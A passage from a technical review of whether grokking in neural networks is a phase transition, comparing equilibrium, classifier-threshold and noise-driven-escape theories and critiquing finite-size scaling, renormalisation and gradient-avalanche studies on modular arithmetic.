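For modular addition, they solved the equations numerically but trained no networks. They point out that the predicted weights are cosines, as in Gromov's networks. This match doesn't establish that the transition is first-order, since a continuous transition could end in the same solution.

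The theory compares networks at equilibrium across different values of the noise, the amount of data or the width, and doesn't describe the course of a single training run. Its calculations also remove the difference between training and test performance, because they assume unlimited data in the cubic case and training on every pair in the modular case. Rubin and colleagues acknowledge that this "washes out" the delay in generalisation.

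They therefore ran a separate experiment with only 600 examples, training 50 networks at each of three widths for 7 million epochs. As they reduced the width from 2,800 to 700 neurons, two new minima appeared in the measured action. At the smallest width, the test loss stayed flat or rose slightly for a long time and then dropped sharply. The experiment links the two-state picture to delayed generalisation in one task, but the equilibrium theory doesn't predict when the test loss should drop.

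### Test error that vanishes continuously

Žunkovič and Ilievski (2022), in *Grokking phase transitions in learning local rules with gradient descent*, use time as the control parameter and test error as the order parameter. They assume the features are already in place and only a linear classifier remains to be trained. Their large-system limit is an infinite test set, so the error can take any value instead of changing in steps of one example.

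In the simplest case, the examples are points on a line. Positive examples lie to the right of $\delta$ and negative ones to the left of $-\delta$, and both become exponentially rarer farther out. The classifier has one adjustable number, a threshold $b$, and calls every point to its right positive. Without regularisation, gradient descent moves the threshold towards the average training input $\bar x$:

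$$\frac{db}{dt} = \bar x - b, \qquad b(t) = \bar x + (b_0 - \bar x)e^{-t}.$$

If the threshold starts too far to the right, it misclassifies the positive examples between $\delta$ and $b$. Half of all examples are positive, so the test error is

$$E(t) = \tfrac12\left(1 - e^{-(b(t)-\delta)}\right)$$

until $b$ reaches $\delta$, and zero afterwards. Call that moment $t_0$. Just before it, the threshold moves at a speed of $\delta - \bar x$, which gives

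$$E(t) \approx \tfrac12(\delta - \bar x)(t_0 - t).$$

For example, let $\delta = 1$, $\bar x = 0.7$ and $b_0 = 21$, and suppose the closest positive training example is at 6:

| Time | Threshold | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| 1.34 | 6.00 | 49.7% |
| 3.00 | 1.71 | 25% |
| 4.00 | 1.07 | 3.5% |
| 4.21 | 1.00 | 0 |

The training error reaches zero at time 1.34, when the threshold passes the closest training example, but the test error takes until 4.21.

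This delay requires an unusual training set with no examples near the gap, so Žunkovič and Ilievski shift the training examples away from the boundary. According to the 2024 journal version, typical training sets show no grokking in either of its solvable models. Žunkovič and Ilievski don't model how a network forms its features, and the threshold doesn't change abruptly as it passes $\delta$. The kink in the error comes from the empty gap between the classes. Like the linear student of Levi and colleagues, this model can have a delay without an abrupt internal change.

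### What the exponent measures

In general, Žunkovič and Ilievski find that the error approaches zero as

$$E(t) \propto (t_0 - t)^{\nu}.$$

The exponent $\nu$ describes how the error falls to zero. Whenever the time left before it reaches zero halves, the error falls by a factor of $2^\nu$, so it halves if $\nu = 1$ and falls to a quarter if $\nu = 2$. If $\nu$ is less than 1, the curve steepens until it reaches zero, so it can look like a jump in a plot with widely spaced points.

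Their second model places each class in a $D$-dimensional ball. The last misclassified points lie in a thin cap that the classifier's boundary cuts off one ball. The cap's volume scales as its thickness to the power $(D+1)/2$, so $\nu = (D+1)/2$, or 2 in three dimensions. If the density of examples grows towards the ball's surface as the distance from it to the power $-\xi$, the exponent drops to $(D+1)/2 - \xi$. The exponent therefore depends on how the data are distributed near the boundary and not on the strength of regularisation.

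They tested this on rule 30, a cellular automaton in which each cell's next state depends on its own current state and those of its two neighbours. The student was a small tensor network. With randomly chosen features held fixed, three examples had exponents of 0.85, 0.75 and 0.84. The formula reproduced the measured $\xi$ reasonably well in two of them. However, the derivation assumes that $\xi$ is between 0 and 1, and all three measured values were above 1.

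With features built by hand to identify only the two neighbours' states, the average error instead jumped by 1/4. The two neighbours have only four combinations of states, so the examples are no longer spread continuously and the boundary cannot move across them gradually. The same task and kind of classifier can have a first-order or a continuous transition in test error, depending on the features.

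When the features were trained too, grokking became typical and the solvable theory no longer applied. The fitted exponent was about 2.5 without regularisation and 0.7 to 0.9 with it, whereas regularisation does not affect the exponent in the solvable models.

These exponents come from averages over about 1,000 runs, aligned at the moment each run first reached zero test error. Such an average can be smooth even if individual runs change in steps at different times. In the single runs shown, the effective dimension of the features changed in steps that coincided with spikes in the training loss. The average dimension fell sharply just before the error reached zero, but some runs had simple features and a high error, and others the reverse.

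### Escape from a state that lacks a feature

Rubin and colleagues leave open how long a network takes to move from one minimum to another. *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks* (Ersoy and Wiesner, 2026) proposes that grokking is this waiting time. A network can be stuck in a metastable state (a local minimum that isn't the lowest) until the randomness of training pushes it over the barrier.

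Their minimal model is a deep linear network, a chain of weight matrices with no nonlinear neurons between them. The order parameter is the strength $\lambda$ with which the network has learned one feature of the data. For a chain of three matrices and a regularisation strength $\beta$, the loss from a feature of true strength $\eta$ is

$$E(\lambda) = \tfrac12(\lambda - \eta)^2 + \tfrac{3\beta}{2}\lambda^{2/3}.$$

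The penalty rises very steeply near $\lambda = 0$, so ignoring the feature is always a local minimum. If regularisation is weak enough, a second minimum exists at which the network has learned the feature. With $\eta = 0.8$, the formula gives:

| $\beta$ | Loss without the feature | Top of the barrier | Loss with the feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.320 | 0.333 | 0.281 |
| 0.32 | 0.320 | 0.348 | 0.340 |
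| 0.40 | 0.320 | no barrier | no second minimum |

If regularisation increases slowly, a network that has the feature keeps it until the second minimum disappears, at $\beta = 0.35$. If regularisation then decreases, the network doesn't regain the feature at the same point, because it first has to cross the barrier. This dependence on history is called hysteresis. The two minima exist in a network of fixed size, so the theory doesn't require a large-system limit.

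Each training step uses a random batch of examples, which makes the gradient noisy. Ersoy and Wiesner treat this noise as a temperature proportional to the learning rate divided by the batch size. The average escape time is then

$$\tau = \tau_0\, e^{K B/\eta_{\text{lr}}},$$

where $B$ is the batch size, $\eta_{\text{lr}}$ the learning rate and $K$ a constant that grows with the barrier. If the exponential factor is 100, doubling the batch size raises it to 10,000.

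### How far the escape experiments go

Ersoy and Wiesner trained small linear networks on data with two features. From random weights, the networks learned both in about 10 epochs. To create a delay, they first trained networks under regularisation strong enough to remove the weaker feature, then reduced the regularisation to 0.32. These networks took about 5,500 epochs to learn the weaker feature. Networks that started with neither feature learned them one after the other and took more than 10,000 epochs. The experiments show that a trapped network can escape late and abruptly, but not that ordinary training traps networks.

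Across five learning rates, the logarithm of the escape time was nearly linear in $B/\eta_{\text{lr}}$ ($R^2 = 0.991$). The batch size was always 64, so the experiment tested the predicted dependence on learning rate but not on batch size. A lower learning rate also slows training when there is no barrier to cross, so the fit is weaker evidence for noise-driven escape. The effective barrier from the fit was 0.15, about 50 times the 0.003 calculated for the easiest path. The paper attributes the difference to the many other directions in which the weights can move.

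According to the formula, the two states have equal loss at $\beta = 0.295$. At the main setting, $\beta = 0.32$, the state without the weaker feature has the lower loss, as the table shows, yet Ersoy and Wiesner describe the networks as escaping from it to the global minimum. A different scaling of the penalty could explain this discrepancy, but the critical strengths they measured, 0.36 and 0.42, are close to the formula's 0.35 and 0.41.

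Another experiment used only 25 training examples to produce a gap between training and test error. In the trapped network, both errors stayed on a plateau for about 1,500 epochs and then fell. The network had not fitted its training data beforehand, so this is not grokking in the usual sense. The stated batch size of 64 is larger than the training set, so unless the batches contained repeated examples, every step used all the data and there was no batch noise to drive an escape.

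The theory has the same difficulty with standard grokking experiments. The transformer of Nanda and colleagues used every training pair at every step and still grokked. The proposed barriers require weight decay, but Gromov's network grokked without it. In the linear model, a barrier also requires at least two hidden layers, and Gromov's network had only one.

For nonlinear networks, Ersoy and Wiesner rely on earlier work and preliminary experiments in which networks with sigmoid and tanh neurons had similar first-order transitions as regularisation changed. They measured the escape-time law only in the linear model. Their theory also predicts that a task with several features should be learned in up to as many stages as it has features, and that deeper networks should take longer to undergo the transition.

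### Why the theories can all be right

| | Rubin and colleagues | Žunkovič and Ilievski | Ersoy and Wiesner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | One hidden layer, nonlinear, at equilibrium | Linear classifier on fixed features | Deep linear network |
| Order parameter | A neuron's overlap with the teacher, or its strength at one frequency | Test error | Strength of a learned feature |
| Control parameter | Noise, amount of data or width | Training time | Regularisation |
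| Limit | Width and input size (or modulus) grow together, with unlimited data or every pair | Infinite test set | None |
| Does it jump? | Yes, neuron by neuron | No, except with the hand-built features | Yes |

A network's neurons could switch one at a time, as Rubin and colleagues predict, while its total error changes continuously. Noise could determine how long the first switch takes. Once the features exist, the last test errors could disappear as a power of the remaining time. Bi and colleagues note that neither a delay nor a sharp reorganisation implies a particular order of transition.

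The transition is meant to explain test error, so a power law in test error is weak evidence about whether the network's internal state changed abruptly.

### Observations that would favour each theory

Hysteresis would support the theories with coexisting states. Varma and colleagues showed that networks can lose the rule when they continue training on too few pairs. A sign of hysteresis would be trained networks keeping the rule at dataset sizes where new networks never find it. The new networks would need very long training, because slow learning can look the same as a barrier. Ersoy and Wiesner cite work that found no entropy barrier in grokking and compares it to the slow relaxation of glass.

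Researchers could test noise-driven escape by varying the batch size and learning rate separately, starting from identical memorising networks. If escape is a chance event with a constant rate, about 37% of the networks should still not have escaped after the average escape time. In Barak and colleagues' experiments on sparse parity, the order of examples hardly affected the learning time, which counts against this mechanism for that task.

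A two-peaked distribution of an internal measure across networks that differ only in their random starts, compared at the same training time, would also suggest coexisting states. A histogram over the neurons of one network would test Rubin and colleagues' theory more directly. Doshi and colleagues found that neurons split into groups with high and low inverse participation ratios, but the low group had memorised wrong labels, so the split has another explanation.

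Two peaks in the distribution of grokking times are much weaker evidence of a first-order transition. Žunkovič and Ilievski's ball model has a continuous transition but still produces two peaks, because some starting weights lead to quick generalisation and others lead to it only after a slower part of the weights decays. They also saw two peaks in most of their tests with fixed features.

Their own theory would gain support if test error in individual runs followed a power law whose exponent matched the density of examples near the class boundary. For an internal order parameter, growing fluctuations would be better evidence of a continuous transition. *Phase Transitions in Attention* (2026) shows why with the action $S(m) = \tfrac{A}{2}m^2 + \tfrac{1}{4}m^4$ (with one constant set to 1 here). As $A$ falls to zero, the minimum at $m = 0$ becomes flat and $m$ fluctuates more widely. Once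 $A$ is negative, the minimum moves smoothly away from zero, to $m = \sqrt{-A}$.

In Rubin and colleagues' theory of modular addition, the minimum at zero doesn't flatten before the transition. They suggest that a few outlying neurons reaching the other state early can serve as a warning.

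## Finite-size tests of whether grokking is a phase transition

Physicists distinguish a phase transition from a crossover by repeating a measurement on larger and larger systems, because both can produce a steep curve at a single system size. Bi and colleagues did this for modular addition and found evidence against one simple kind of crossover, but could not determine whether the transition was first-order or continuous.

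### Steepness at a single size

*Measuring Sharpness in Grokking* measures steepness by fitting the same S-shaped curve to training accuracy and to test accuracy:

$$A(t) = a\,\operatorname{erf}\big(s\,(t-t^*)\big) + b.$$

Here $t^*$ is the middle of the rise, $s$ is its steepness, and $a$ and $b$ set the range of accuracy. The fit uses the whole curve, so it is less sensitive to noise than the first crossing of a threshold. The relative sharpness is $s$ for test accuracy divided by $s$ for training accuracy.

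Longer delays came with more gradual rises in both the linear model of Levi and colleagues and the small parity network mentioned above. If we keep only the exponential decay in the linear model's late-time formulas and use a learning rate of 0.01, test accuracy takes about 275 steps to climb from 10% to 90% with ten training examples per input dimension, but about 59,000 steps with 1.1.

Those formulas describe an infinitely large system, because Levi and colleagues let the numbers of input dimensions and examples grow without limit at a fixed ratio. Accuracy still rises smoothly, so the rise isn't a phase transition in time. But the delay grows without limit as the ratio approaches one example per dimension. *Grokking at the Edge of Linear Separability* (2024) argues that grokking in modular arithmetic also happens near a critical amount of data, where training becomes slow. A model can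 therefore have a sharp threshold in the amount of data and still improve smoothly during each run.

### How physicists test for a transition

Take a magnet of length $L$ with $N$ atoms, and let $m$ be its magnetisation per atom. Near a continuous transition at temperature $T_c$, theory predicts

$$m = L^{-\beta/\nu}\,F\big((T-T_c)\,L^{1/\nu}\big),$$

where $\beta$ and $\nu$ are constants called critical exponents and $F$ is the same curve for every size. The change in $m$ therefore happens over a temperature range proportional to $L^{-1/\nu}$. If $\nu = 1$, doubling the length halves that range. In a crossover, the curves stop getting steeper beyond some size.

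The second test uses the Binder cumulant, which describes the shape of the distribution of $m$ over many samples:

$$U_4 = 1 - \frac{\langle m^4\rangle}{3\langle m^2\rangle^2}.$$

The angle brackets are averages. $U_4$ is 0 in a hot magnet, where $m$ follows a bell curve around zero, and 2/3 in a cold one, where $m$ is close to either $+m_0$ or $-m_0$. Larger magnets come closer to these values on either side of the transition, so the curves for different sizes cross near $T_c$. The test fails if the crossings don't settle on one point. *Information-Driven Phase Transition on Weighted Graphs with Spontaneous Dimensional Sensitivity* (2026) reports such a failure in a physics model run at 144, 256 and 400 nodes. The crossings spread apart as the model grew, which the paper cites as evidence of a crossover.

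The third test measures fluctuations through the susceptibility:

$$\chi = N\left(\langle m^2\rangle - \langle m\rangle^2\right).$$

Far from a transition, distant parts of the magnet fluctuate independently, so the variance of their average falls as $1/N$ and $\chi$ stays the same as $N$ grows. The peak of $\chi$ grows in proportion to $N$ at a first-order transition and stops growing in a crossover. At a continuous transition, it grows as $L^{\gamma/\nu}$, where $\gamma$ is another critical exponent.

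It makes sense to ask about the order of the transition only then. Near a first-order transition, the histogram of $m$ has two peaks, one for each coexisting state. $U_4$ can also become negative, and its minimum deepens as the system grows. For example, if 10% of samples have $m = 1$ and the rest have $m = 0$, then $U_4 = 1 - 0.1/0.03$, or about −2.3. A continuous transition has no such deepening minimum.

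### The experiment of Bi and colleagues

Bi and colleagues used the modulus $p$ as the size and the training fraction $f$ as the control parameter. Their order parameter is the head-tail contrast (HTC), which measures how much of the variation in the network's last hidden representation lies along its five strongest directions. If $q_j$ is the share of variance along the $j$th strongest direction, then

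$$m_{\text{HTC}} = \ln\frac{q_1+\dots+q_5}{q_6+\dots+q_d}.$$

HTC is 0 when the top-five share is 50%, about 2.2 when it is 90% and about 4.6 when it is 99%. Like effective rank, HTC can be computed without knowing that the solution consists of waves.

Bi and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer of width 128 for up to 40,000 steps. The first grid had 13 primes from 53 to 251, ten training fractions from 15% to 80%, and 50 random seeds per setting, for a total of 6,500 networks for addition. The second grid had six primes from 149 to 397 and 11 fractions from 36% to 46%, for another 3,300 networks. All 50 networks at a setting had the same training pairs. They computed HTC on pairs outside the training set and averaged it over the last 40 checkpoints, which cover about 1,000 steps.

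| | First grid | Denser grid |
|---|---|---|
| Training fraction where Binder curves cross | 0.390 | 0.418 |
| Spread of the crossings | 0.057 | 0.019 |
| AIC difference in favour of a transition | 11.4 | 16.8 |
| Binder minimum, extrapolated to infinite $p$ | 0.001 ± 0.157 | −0.67 ± 0.11 |

HTC changed more steeply with $f$ at larger primes, and the crossings did not drift significantly with size within either grid. Bi and colleagues had excluded outlying crossings, keeping only those on what they call the dominant branch. The estimates from the two grids differ by 0.028, more than the spread on the denser grid, so that spread understates the uncertainty in the boundary's location.

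To test for a crossover, they fitted the peak susceptibility across primes with a power law, $p^{\gamma/\nu}$, and with a curve that levels off as $1 - e^{-bp}$. They compared the fits using the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which rises with both the error and the number of parameters. Both curves have two parameters, so the difference in AIC depends only on the errors. If each prime contributes one data point, the differences of 11.4 and 16.8 mean that the levelling curve's squared errors were about 2.4 and 16 times those of the power law.

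Subtraction and multiplication gave similar results on the first grid, with AIC differences of 9.2 and 8.7. Bi and colleagues also specified four results that would each have counted against a transition, none of which occurred: curves that didn't sharpen, crossings that drifted, fluctuations that levelled off, and a crossing that disappeared on the denser grid.

The result compares trained networks across different amounts of data, so it doesn't show that anything jumps while a single network trains. A network can also generalise without a plateau first, as did the transformers that Nanda and colleagues trained on 60% or more of the pairs. With 30% to 50% of the pairs, their transformers grokked, and with 10% or 20% they did not generalise within 40,000 epochs. Their boundary is therefore at a lower data fraction than the crossing Bi and colleagues found, so its position depends on the setup.

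### Why the order is unresolved

On the first grid, the extrapolated Binder minimum was close to zero, which suggests a continuous transition. On the denser grid, the minimum was negative for the two largest primes, as expected for the first-order transition that Rubin and colleagues predict. But the distribution of HTC over the 50 seeds had only one peak in every setting Bi and colleagues examined.

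A negative minimum is weak evidence for two states here, because a single unusual network can produce it. If 49 networks had an HTC of 1 and one had an HTC of 4.6, $U_4$ would be −0.68. $U_4$ also depends on where zero is, and adding 1 to all 50 values would change it to +0.43. Magnetisation has a natural zero, but an HTC of zero only means that the top five directions carry half the variance. Bi and colleagues call HTC positive-definite, yet it would be −3.2 if the variance were spread evenly over 128 directions. They avoid interpreting the absolute values of $U_4$ as one would for a magnet, but the choice of zero can also change where the crossings occur.

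The single peak is not strong evidence against a first-order transition either. The test for two peaks required a clear gap with similar numbers of networks on both sides, whereas negative values of $U_4$ tend to appear when only a few networks are in the high state. With half the networks at 0 and half at 1, $U_4$ would be +1/3. The two tests are therefore most sensitive at slightly different training fractions, and the two groups could be balanced only in a narrow range that falls between two of the fractions tested.

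The critical exponents don't help, because Bi and colleagues could not measure them reliably. Their estimates of $1/\nu$ ranged from 0.5 to 3.0. As $p$ increases from 53 to 397, the transition would become 2.7 times narrower if $1/\nu$ were 0.5 and about 420 times narrower if it were 3.0.

### Is the modulus a measure of size?

Zhao would accept width, data or compute as the quantity to enlarge, whereas Bi and colleagues enlarge only $p$. Because they keep the training method fixed, larger tasks get less training per example. In 40,000 steps, with batches of 512 pairs and a training fraction of 40%, the network trains on each pair roughly 18,000 times at $p = 53$ but only 325 times at $p = 397$. They also keep the network's width at 128, and acknowledge that its capacity could become the limit at much larger $p$.

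The 40,000-step limit could also shift the apparent boundary. *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* finds that grokking time is proportional to about $f^{-2}$ across 297 runs. If this held near the boundary, doubling the step limit would move a boundary at 40% down to about 28%. Such a power law has no critical fraction at which grokking time becomes infinite. To distinguish a true boundary from one caused by the time limit, researchers could repeat the experiment with several step limits and check whether the crossings stay in place.

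There is theoretical reason to doubt that the critical fraction is the same for every $p$. In *Why Do You Grok?* (2024), Mohamadi, Li and colleagues proved that a two-layer network learning modular addition needs at least a constant fraction of all pairs to generalise early in training, when its features have barely changed. Once its features change, a network with suitably limited weights can generalise from a fraction that shrinks roughly as $p^{-1/3}$, which would halve the required fraction between $p = 53$ and $p = 397$. The proof concerns a different architecture, so it doesn't contradict the crossings that Bi and colleagues found, but a fixed boundary might be specific to their network and training time.

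The delay may also disappear as $p$ grows. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* trained networks of 18 widths at $p = 197$ and found that at every width, at least one random seed had no delay. In that setup, the limit of large $p$ might have a boundary between learning the rule and failing to learn it, but no grokking. Bi and colleagues observed grokking at $p = 113$, but a boundary at larger primes isn't by itself evidence that generalisation is delayed there.

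### Fluctuations over random seeds

Bi and colleagues calculated susceptibility by multiplying the variance of HTC over random seeds by the number of seeds, which was always 50. They argue that this factor doesn't affect whether the peak grows. That is true of a constant factor, but the physical formula uses a factor $N$ that increases with size and so can affect the peak's growth.

Without that factor, standard theory predicts that the variance of $m$ shrinks as $L^{-2\beta/\nu}$ at a continuous transition and approaches a constant at a first-order transition. In a crossover, it should shrink faster than at a continuous transition. A variance that grows with $p$ is therefore evidence against an ordinary crossover, but the theory doesn't predict growth at either kind of transition. The variance may grow because HTC has no upper limit. If the gap between memorising and generalising networks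 widens with $p$, the variance will increase even if the mix of networks stays the same.

The crossover that Bi and colleagues tested was also very simple. The curve $1 - e^{-bp}$ cannot grow faster than linearly in $p$, so it would fit badly if the peak grew faster than that over the tested primes and levelled off later. They describe the comparison as a test against a simple alternative, not against every possible crossover.

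Some of the variance could come from when each network grokked. A run could stop 5,000 steps after grokking if the standard deviation of HTC over 20 checkpoints was below 0.02. A steady drift could pass this check and still change HTC by 1.4 over 10,000 steps, which is equivalent to the top-five share rising from 50% to 80%. Truong found that representations can keep compressing for longer than that after grokking, especially in transformers with LayerNorm, which Bi and colleagues used. Near the boundary, networks that grok early could therefore have different HTCs from networks that grok just before the step limit, even if they would eventually reach the same value.

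### The cutoff of five directions

Bi and colleagues obtained consistent crossings with a cutoff of three or five directions, but a cutoff of ten weakened the separation at large $p$. The cutoff might matter because each key frequency in the reverse-engineered solutions uses two directions. In an idealised network with equally strong directions and no noise, three key frequencies would give a top-five share of 5/6 and an HTC of 1.6. The HTC would fall to 0.5 with four key frequencies and to 0 with five.

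All three networks would have learned the rule perfectly. Random starting weights affect how many key frequencies a network uses, so some of the variation in HTC could reflect different versions of the solution rather than different regimes. Researchers could check this by repeating the analysis with a Fourier measure. Bi and colleagues avoided Fourier measures because they require knowing the right waves, but those waves are known for addition.

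### Larger moduli and the spread of grokking times

*Scaling and Renormalization in Neural Networks* also uses $p$ as the size, but looks at changes during training. Across 350 runs with seven moduli, it records the epoch $e_{50}$ at which each run reaches 50% test accuracy. The relative spread of $e_{50}$ (its standard deviation divided by its mean) shrinks as $p^{-1/\nu}$ with $\nu \approx 1.4$. Doubling $p$ therefore divides the relative spread by about 1.6.

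We would expect this sharpening from a transition in training time, but there is a simpler explanation. In the study's main experiment, each run had different random training pairs and starting weights. If the same was true here, grokking times would become more alike at larger $p$ partly because large random training sets resemble each other more than small ones. The spread between runs also doesn't measure how abruptly any one network changes.

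The paper derives almost the same value of $\nu$, 1.444, by merging neighbouring neurons into pairs and measuring how their interactions change. This method, the renormalisation group, comes from the study of continuous transitions. However, the calculation fits a local rule to 65 combinations of epoch and weight decay, and the central combination counts for more than the other 64 together. It also takes epoch 145 as the critical point, although the fluctuations peak at epoch 118. In a continuous transition, these two epochs should move closer together as the system grows, but the paper gives the fluctuation peak for only one modulus.

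### Gradient avalanches

Wang (2026), in *Dimensional Criticality at Grokking Across MLPs and Transformers*, compares networks of different sizes around the grokking step. The measure comes from a model of earthquakes, in which stress at one point can set off slips at its neighbours:

1. Take the gradient of the loss, which has one entry for each of the network's $N$ parameters, and place the entries on a fixed random graph.
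2. Mark every entry whose size is above the 90th percentile as active.
3. Let each active entry pass 30% of its value to its neighbours, which may push them over the threshold. Repeat for up to 20 rounds.
4. Count all the active updates. This is the avalanche size.

Wang then fits the largest avalanche in an epoch, $s_{\max}$, across networks with different numbers of parameters:

$$s_{\max} \propto N^{D}.$$

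If the effective dimension $D$ is 1, doubling the number of parameters doubles the size of the largest avalanche. Larger networks can grok at very different times, so Wang lines up the runs by relative time, $(\text{epoch} - g)/g$, where $g$ is the epoch at which test accuracy passes 99%.

| | Modular addition | Exclusive-or |
|---|---|---|
| Network | Transformer, $p = 59$ | One hidden layer |
| Sizes | 6 widths, 6,635 to 115,003 parameters | 8 widths, 81 to 2,001 parameters |
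| $D$ before the transition | 1.12 ± 0.02 | 0.90 ± 0.02 |
| $D$ after the transition | 0.92 ± 0.02 | 1.20 ± 0.02 |

The exclusive-or results come from Wang's other paper, *Grokking as Dimensional Phase Transition in Neural Networks*. That task has only four inputs, and the network trains on all of them, so there is no test set and no delayed generalisation. The paper says that the modular addition study confirms an "identical" signature, even though $D$ falls in one task and rises in the other. A high or low $D$ therefore can't identify generalising networks unless one knows whether $D$ rises or falls in that task.

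In Wang's controls, $D$ stayed above 1 in modular addition runs that never grokked, and the crossing for a second prime, 47, was similar to that for 59. Random, unstructured gradients gave $D \approx 1$ on every graph tested. This is unsurprising, because the threshold makes 10% of the entries active at the start whatever the network's size, so the first round of every avalanche already grows in proportion to $N$. Wang therefore treats $D$ crossing 1, rather than $D$ being near 1, as the signature of grokking.

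In some runs, the redistributed gradients also changed the weights, so Wang repeated the measurement without letting them affect training. Near the transition, this changed $D$ for modular addition by up to 0.14. Wang considers the difference small, but it is larger than the distance of either average from 1. The evidence therefore supports the direction of the change in $D$ better than the claim that $D$ crosses exactly 1 at grokking.

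The crossing also depends on aligning the runs. When Wang plotted $D$ against the actual epoch, there was no evident crossing, because networks of different widths grokked anywhere from epoch 29 to epoch 3,000. But when the runs are aligned, the halfway point to grokking comes after about 15 epochs for the fastest network and 1,500 for the slowest, so differences that the fit attributes to size could come from training time.

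Even if the crossing is real, these studies don't test for a phase transition the way Bi and colleagues do. Computing $D$ requires comparing networks of different sizes, so it has no value for a single network, and one can't test whether its change becomes sharper as the network grows.
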